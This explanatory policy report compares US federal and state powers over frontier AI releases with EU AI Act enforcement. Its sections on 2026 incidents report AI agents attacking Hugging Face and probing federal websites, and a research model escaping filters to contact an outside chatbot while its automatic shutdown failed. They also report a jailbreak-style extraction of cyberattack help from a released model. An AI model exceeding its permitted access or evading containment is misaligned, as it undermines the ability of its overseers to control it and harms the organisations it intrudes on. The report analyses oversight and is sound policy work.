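The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends on businesses adopting AI faster without state laws, and on this raising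 productivity and taxable income. CCIA chose its own figures for adoption and productivity. If the effect on adoption were half as large and the revenue fell in proportion, the extra revenue would be about $280 billion.

The estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of the FRONTIER Act. CCIA's figure covers preemption of state AI laws in general, while section 9 would mainly displace disclosure and audit duties for a handful of developers. State rules for banks, employers and hospitals that use AI would remain, and those rules seem more likely to slow adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law.

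Industry groups have a reason to prefer lobbying Congress once to lobbying fifty state governments. CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The groups also want the national rules to be light. NetChoice, another industry group, generally supported the June draft but told Roll Call that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

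Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, although he opposes broad preemption. He thinks no state can match the federal government's staff, money and experience with technical regulation. In California, xAI complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by demanding little of them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the reviewers of the largest developers.

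These benefits depend on whether the Commerce Department wants to use its powers. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. A federal minimum would give the department the same powers and leave states free to act if it did not use them.

### The case for state power

Bullock objected to the June draft mainly because it could block laws that states have not yet written. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expects them to adopt stronger ones as the risks become harder to deny. A broad ban could lock in the rules of 2026 even if later models needed stricter ones. He would accept a federal law that replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Section 9 comes close to this, but it has no end date.

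ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" and described state legislators as a backstop when Congress stalls. On 16 September, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a strong federal floor. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Knowledge signed the letter. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also supports the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that some of the bill's supporters would welcome a floor.

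One argument for the FRONTIER Act is that it can adapt without new state laws. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, praises the bill for keeping today's technical standards out of statute and for generally leaving states authority over deployment and use. The Commerce Department could update its requirements for frameworks every year, but it could not lower the compute threshold, and only Congress could add a new kind of duty.

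Another reply, which has some merit, is that a floor would leave developers with the patchwork they complain about. The three frontier laws are now so alike that complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one, but they may diverge. California published recommendations on 18 November calling for state-set baseline safety standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If New York then set different standards, a developer might have to meet both. A floor could reduce this problem by letting a developer use one report or audit for several states, while still allowing each state to require more.

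### After the November elections

Trahan proposed the federal minimum 16 days after the elections, and Democrats take the House majority in January. The elections probably strengthened the case for a minimum, but the coalition had already asked for one in September. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, and another House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

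The FRONTIER Act has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would then need to keep enough Republican support for a federal minimum that gives up much of the uniformity Obernolte wanted. The president could also veto it, since the White House framework of March asked Congress to preempt state laws.

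Unless Congress acts in the last weeks of the session, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January with no federal statute overriding them.

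## What federal bodies can do about a model release today

No federal statute covers frontier AI, so no federal agency has a general power to approve a model before release. Federal officials have relied mostly on voluntary programmes. In June 2026 they also used export controls to take a model off the market.

| Instrument | Who decides | Effect on a release | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June 2026 order | The developer, which may decline | Up to 30 days of government access before outside partners get the model | Review framework still confidential in September |
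| Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer, by agreement | Advice only | No power to stop a release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The developer and its board | Internal checks and an outside auditor | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Can bar foreign nationals from a model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
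| Procurement | Each federal agency, as a buyer | Can refuse a model or set terms for buying it | No known case of stopping a release |
| Defense Production Act | The president | Can demand information and put defence orders first | Reports from developers, under a 2023 order that no longer applies |

### A review that developers may decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that he had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but decided against it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness.

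The signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The state laws are based on training compute, but this designation depends on what a model can do, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations could qualify. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, because the tests cover only cyber capabilities.

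The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and choose those partners with officials. Suppose the San Francisco company plans to give a few banks early access to its successor model on 1 March 2027 and to release it publicly in April. It could give the government access as early as 30 January. If the NSA found on 20 February that the model could break into power grids, officials could ask the company to wait, but the order gives them no power to require it.

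The order's section on model reviews cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This restriction does not limit powers that agencies get from other sources, and another clause expressly preserves those powers.

Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the order as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Steptoe, another law firm, says developers face no mandatory hurdle but have incentives to take part. It is hard to check how well the reviews work, because the framework was not public on 9 September, when a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

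The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models before release, but only with the developer's consent. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. If CAISI's staff found a dangerous capability, they could warn the developer and other officials, but they could not block the release.

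The June order does not mention CAISI, and it provides for consultation with the Commerce Department only through the head of the standards institute. The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI much more authority. Bullock notes that the draft would have moved CAISI out of the standards institute, authorised $100 million a year for it and let it write rules for auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that draft, gives the rulemaking to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

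### The White House Accord

Six companies made broader promises on 29 September 2026, when their executives and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text:

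1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended access to other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

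No government official has a role in any of these layers. The president called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. They have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce their controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

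*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore release a new model on 2 January, before its auditor had started work, and still have met the first deadline. The accord will put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them, but Illinois can fine a company that doesn't have one. The FTC might be able to act if a company advertised an outside audit that never took place, since that could be deceptive under Section 5. Its case would be about the false claim, and the model would probably stay on sale.

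### How the government took Fable offline

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model with strong cyber capabilities. Before the launch, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Researchers later found a way to get information from Fable that could help with cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports the White House's account, given by David Sacks, co-chair of a presidential council of science advisers. Sacks said that the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

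The government then sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) dates the letter to 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, told other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

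Anthropic wrote that the government cited "national security authorities", without naming a statute. Bullock attributes the decision to the Commerce Department, which usually bases export controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's staff.

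The legal basis is open to doubt. Bullock calls the authorities "potentially legally questionable" and says they were not designed with frontier AI in mind. One difficulty is that Fable's customers receive answers but never the model itself, and the Commerce Department has generally treated selling the use of software over the internet as a service, not as an export of the software. But Congress gave the department wide discretion over national security and exempted most of its export decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a developer would mainly have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

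The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account, but the government published no evidence to check it against. Bullock takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but he criticizes officials for being caught by surprise and improvising a heavy-handed response with no due process for the company.

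The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable returned to the public the next day. The order had made the model unavailable to customers for more than two weeks and led Anthropic to change it. The Commerce Department therefore had effective authority in this case, meaning the practical ability to make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model.

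Developers still release models without asking permission, so Bullock goes a little far in calling the result of a single order a de facto licensing regime. But after June, a developer that gets an informal request from the White House knows that an order may follow if it refuses. Some developers may delay a release on request, and the public might never hear of it.

Export controls are still a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model. A company that could reliably check citizenship could obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's network. The controls also come too late for a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

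### Procurement and the Defense Production Act

The federal government is a large customer, and it can refuse to buy a model or make safety tests a condition of a contract. In July 2025 the president used this power to influence how models behave, ordering agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer that fails such a condition loses federal sales but can still sell to everyone else, so the power is strongest over companies that depend on government contracts.

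The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president stronger powers over private companies, including the power to require information about industries that matter for defence. Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order by President Biden, used the act to require developers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. A new president could issue a similar order if Congress keeps renewing the act, most of which expires periodically.

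Using the act to stop a release would be harder. The president can make a company fill defence orders before its other orders and can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In theory, an official could reserve so much of a cloud company's capacity for military work that a developer had to postpone a launch. But before using these powers to control distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous to sell would struggle to present that as a shortage. No president appears to have used the act in this way against an AI model.

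### Pauses that OpenAI chose

Developers themselves have imposed the other major halts of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the pause.

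The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

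OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This left OpenAI to judge when it had met that condition.

These pauses affected training and internal work more directly than sales, but OpenAI also delayed a release. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

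No public authority appears to have ordered any of this. OpenAI was under pressure because its agents had also probed federal websites in unexpected ways and the Senate had begun investigating the Hugging Face attack. A Senate committee can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot order a halt to training. The president opposed a general slowdown and told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

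Probably no authority could have ordered the training pauses directly. California can penalise a developer for a missing report but has no explicit power to stop a training run, and the EU's power to restrict a model does not cover research before the model reaches the market. The Commerce Department could perhaps have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, which would have barred foreign employees from working with the model. That might have slowed the project badly, but American employees could have continued the training.

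The Justice Department could investigate the break-ins as computer crimes. The June order directs the US attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. But the main computer crime statute generally requires intent, and OpenAI had apparently not told its agents to break in. A prosecution would also take months, and a conviction would not by itself require the company to stop training.

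If OpenAI had gone ahead with the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Commerce Department could probably have used export controls to block it in practice, as it did with Fable. But the department would first have had to learn how the model behaved and decide that it was dangerous. OpenAI's researchers already knew how it behaved and raised their concerns before the launch.

Voluntary pauses are fast because the people who notice a problem can stop the run the same day, but they require a company to be willing to lose time to its rivals. A joint pause could reduce that disadvantage but might expose the companies to claims that they had agreed to limit competition. TechSpot links public calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for slower development to an antitrust lawsuit. A government order would give the companies a much better defence against such claims.

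### The emergency orders proposed in Congress

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also preempt parts of the state frontier laws, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Federal officials lacked this power in June and September. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order.

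| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days |
| Safeguard | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | Renewal only on a fresh finding |

An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is present or impending, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions or the danger passed.

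A developer could ask for a fast hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could also go to the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then to the appeals court there. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Ignoring a provisional order for its full 45 days could therefore cost up to $450 million per violation.

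Suppose the Commerce Department learns on 1 March 2027, with the bill in force, that the San Francisco company's unreleased model can plan attacks on power grids and that an employee has tried to sell access to it. The secretary could issue a provisional order that day halting all internal use until 15 April. If the department then made a written finding, a final order could extend the halt to 14 July. The secretary could act even though the company had not sold the model, whereas Brussels had no jurisdiction over it without a sale.

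The department would still need to learn of the risk in time to act. Licensed reviewers of the very largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. The San Francisco company would have no such reviewer, so the department would have to rely on the company's own reports, an employee or another agency for a warning.

It is much less certain that the Fable order would have passed this test. Anthropic could have argued that finding minor flaws in software falls far short of the mass casualties or $1 billion in damage that the bill's definition requires. It could also have pointed out that the definition covers help with a cyberweapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", and that rival models could give the same help. The government might have had stronger evidence, but it would have had to put its reasons in writing and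 defend them at a hearing. Anthropic's June statement supported something similar, a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

The September escape of OpenAI's model would also have been a hard case under the bill. The bill's definition includes evading a developer's control, but the secretary would also have had to show a material risk of mass casualties or huge damage. The model contacted a chatbot to answer a research question, which is weak evidence of such a risk. A provisional order might have been possible if officials thought the model could do something worse, especially after the failed shutdown.

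The power would not cover a capable model below the bill's compute threshold. It would also depend heavily on the Commerce Secretary, because Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal body to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary did not believe the danger was real, neither the NSA nor the Justice Department could issue an order on that ground.

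The same clause is meant to protect developers from improvised orders, but a future administration might get around it by describing its concern as an ordinary national security threat, short of an imminent catastrophe, and using export controls again. Anthropic's lawyers would reply that Congress had created section 8 to replace that kind of order, and a court would have to decide whether the administration's stated reason was the real one.

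## How the EU AI Act divides powers between Brussels and the member states

The European Commission already has a power much like the one the FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Secretary. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine one that refuses. But the AI Act puts the Commission in charge of only these models and some products built on them. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the rest.

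### Models and systems

Under the Act, the San Francisco company's trained program is a model. The company's chatbot and the German firm's assistant are AI systems, meaning finished products that people use.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological incidents among these risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. If Anthropic trained a Claude model with 5 × 10^25 operations, California would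 require no transparency report for it, but the EU's strictest model rules would apply.

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" these duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not an independent agency (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A German official therefore cannot fine the San Francisco company for a missing risk assessment, even if all the model's European users are in Germany.

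The rules for systems ban a few practices, such as exploiting vulnerable people, and require chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine. Stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, start on 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for systems unless the Act names another authority. It names the European Data Protection Supervisor for systems that EU institutions use.

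### What the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75 to make this power explicitly exclusive and to extend it to companies in the same group. If the San Francisco company sold its chatbot through an Irish subsidiary, the AI Office would still be in charge. Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if one company makes both the model and the system:

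- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act, such as medical devices, toys and cars;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as safety controls for electricity or water supply;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide, within limits set by another article;
- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges research the law.

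Article 75 also makes the AI Office the supervisor of any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office supervises these systems whoever made the model, and the four exceptions do not apply. If a designated online marketplace built the German firm's assistant into its website, the AI Office would supervise the firm for that product.

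The Digital Services Act and the AI Act can both apply to images made with Grok. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after sexually explicit images made with Grok appeared on the platform. Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned systems that generate such images of real people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if it lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The AI Office would enforce this ban against Grok. But a recital in the Omnibus says that the Commission may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so officials might have to gather some of their evidence again if X refused.

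### Who supervises each product in the example

Suppose that the San Francisco company offers its own chatbot in Europe and that three other organisations build systems on the same model.

| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| The San Francisco company's model | AI Office |
| The company's own chatbot | AI Office |
| The German firm's assistant | National market surveillance authority |
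| A German police force's tool for judging how reliable evidence is | A national data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| A Frankfurt bank's tool for scoring loan applicants | The national financial supervisor |

National authorities oversee the police force and the bank mainly because both built their tools on someone else's model. The exception in Article 75 would apply only if, for example, the bank's own group had trained the general-purpose model.

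That exception is also badly drafted. It covers police, border and financial systems "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. Read literally, the words about police and border authorities would have no effect. A court would probably avoid that result by applying the "insofar as" condition only to financial institutions.

If the police force simply used the company's chatbot, the AI Office would supervise the San Francisco company, and a national authority would supervise the police as a deployer. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider.

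The bank could also turn the company's chatbot into a loan-scoring tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, that would make the bank the provider of a high-risk system, overseen by its financial supervisor. The San Francisco company would then have to give the bank documents, technical access and warnings about known failures, but the Omnibus lifts this duty if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause is easy to add, so many developers will probably include it.

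### A fault in the model

If the update that made the assistant invent debts in Edinburgh also reaches a town council in Hesse, the council may send out letters demanding money. The fault is in the model, but it appears in a system that a German authority supervises. The authority can question the council and the German firm, and it can order the firm to correct or withdraw the assistant if it breaks the Act's rules, but it cannot order the San Francisco company to repair the model. If the same fault affects the company's own chatbot, the AI Office handles it.

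Under the Act, the German authority can involve the AI Office in several ways, depending on what it is investigating. If it is investigating a high-risk system and cannot finish despite all appropriate efforts to get information about the underlying model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*. The AI Office then obtains the information and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

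This procedure would probably not help with the council's letters, because software that drafts letters is unlikely to count as high-risk. It will be of little use for any system before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until then. The authority could instead ask the Commission under Article 88 to use its powers over the model where this is necessary and proportionate, though the article sets no deadline for an answer.

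If the authority instead suspects that the company's own chatbot breaks the Act, it must give the AI Office the provider's name, the facts, the suspected breach and its reasons. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. If the German authority wrote on 1 March 2027, it might not get an answer until 1 July, and the AI Office could refuse to act, giving reasons. A national authority must also cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system breaks the Act and people can use the system directly for a high-risk purpose.

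The German firm can also complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to firms that build systems on a general-purpose model and think its provider has broken the Act's rules for such models.

None of these requests guarantees a remedy, because the rules for models do not require a model to be accurate. The San Francisco company has to give the German firm documents that explain the model's capabilities and limits, and keep them up to date. If it changed the model without updating the documents, the AI Office could probably act. If the documents met the requirements, the invented debts might not breach any duty of a model provider, since a few hundred wrong letters are far from a systemic risk. The AI Office, which oversees the model's provider, would then have no breach to pursue, and the German authority's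 jurisdiction over the assistant would not extend to the cause of the fault.

### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The AI Office prefers to begin with a conversation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says that formal powers are for cases where the dialogues are not enough. A full case against a model provider could go through the following steps:

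1. The AI Office requests documents and information from the provider.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.
3. The Commission requests measures from the provider. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) reproduces the three kinds: compliance with the provider's duties, steps to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
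4. The Commission fines a provider that has broken the rules or ignored a request.

The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 does not repeat that condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, where the general test is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that in an emergency it may ask for a withdrawal before testing the model. A provider would reply that such a drastic step needs at least as much evidence as a milder one, and no court has settled the question.

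The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The AI Office will be responsible for checking some high-risk systems before sale, but it must delegate these checks to approved testing bodies. The checks concern the system's use rather than the dangers of the model itself.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger tools against the systems it supervises than it has against models.

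| | Models | Systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests, with fines for failing to answer | Simple requests or binding decisions |
| Testing | Evaluation of the model | Orders to give access to the system and explain it |
| Inspection of premises | No power | Business premises in the Union |
| Stopping sales | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Can order restriction, withdrawal or recall |
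| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Usually the same, but €35 million or 7% for banned practices |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine for model providers as 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million. The San Francisco company had revenue of $2 billion last year, so it could face a fine of about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If it refused to comply with a binding decision about its chatbot, daily penalties could reach roughly $274,000.

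The AI Office could sometimes use its powers over a chatbot to put pressure on the company that makes the model, but only if the chatbot broke the Act's rules for AI systems. If the chatbot told users that it was a machine and did nothing that the Act bans, the AI Office could hardly use those rules against it for being good at hacking. It would have to rely on the duties about systemic risk, which it enforces through its weaker powers over models.

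National authorities stay involved when the AI Office acts against an AI system. The Office must notify the authority in each market where it plans to restrict or withdraw the system. If a company obstructs an inspection, national officials must help the Office, with police support if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter a building, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the investigation is needed.

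### First uses since August 2026

Providers have had duties for their models since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. That was days after what *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) calls the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

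The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. According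 to Euractiv, a company that does not answer can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that too.

Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Virkkunen has confirmed that the AI Office sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but has not named the companies.

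Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption is a good defence for an unreleased model, but a weaker one for a model that Europeans could already buy when the company tested it, since the exempt period had arguably ended. The Commission can also point out that some duties begin before release, because a provider must notify it when the provider learns that a model in development will be among the most advanced. Even if the Commission could not fine a company for the escape itself, it could probably still ask how the company protects the models it sells in Europe.

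As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have ordered an evaluation, requested a withdrawal or imposed a fine, perhaps partly because the procedure is so new. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the European Commission chooses independent experts and conducts cases that may end in a fine, has been in force only since 10 August. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

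Staffing also constrains the AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before the powers began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than the office's entire reported staff. The Omnibus gives the office more systems to supervise and requires "adequate resources" for it, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

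### Developers outside the Union

The San Francisco company must follow the same rules on AI models as a developer in Paris because it sold its model to the German firm. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered.

A foreign provider must normally appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it sells a model there. The representative keeps copies of the model's documentation and answers requests from the AI Office. This gives officials a contact in the Union, but it does not let them enter a provider's laboratory in San Francisco. Officials have stronger powers over AI systems, but even these allow inspections only of premises in the Union.

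Collecting a fine could also be difficult. Courts in the member states can enforce the Commission's fines against property and bank accounts in the Union, so a large developer with European offices has assets at risk. But American courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments, so a company with no assets in Europe could perhaps refuse to pay and stop selling there.

The EU's main advantage is therefore its market. If a fifth of the San Francisco company's revenue came from the Union, that would be $400 million a year, far more than the largest fine it could face. A company in that position would probably change its model to keep its European customers, but a start-up with one German client might prefer to leave.

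A withdrawal under Article 93 also applies only in the Union. The hospital in Ohio might lose the German firm's assistant if the firm could no longer get the model. But the San Francisco company could still supply the model to the hospital directly, because the Act does not stop an American developer from selling to an American customer.

### What member states may still add

EU lawyers use "full harmonisation" for a law that stops member states from setting stricter or weaker rules on the matters it covers. It works much like ceiling preemption in the United States. The AI Act's first recital suggests that the Act is this kind of law, since it rules out national restrictions that the Act does not explicitly allow.

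Suppose the German parliament copied the Illinois law and required a yearly independent audit of every frontier developer that sells in Germany. The San Francisco company would argue that the Act already sets the duties of model providers and gives only the Commission the power to enforce them. Germany could reply that the Act has no rule on yearly audits and that a recital is not binding. The company would probably win, because a separate audit for each of the 27 member states would bring back the divided market that the Act is meant to prevent. A German court would then have to disregard the national law, perhaps after asking the Court of Justice for a ruling.

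Once the Union has harmonised a subject, the EU treaties allow a member state to introduce stricter rules only if it has new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and only if the problem is specific to that state. It must also notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject the rules. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous everywhere, so Germany, for example, would struggle to show that the problem was specific to Germany.

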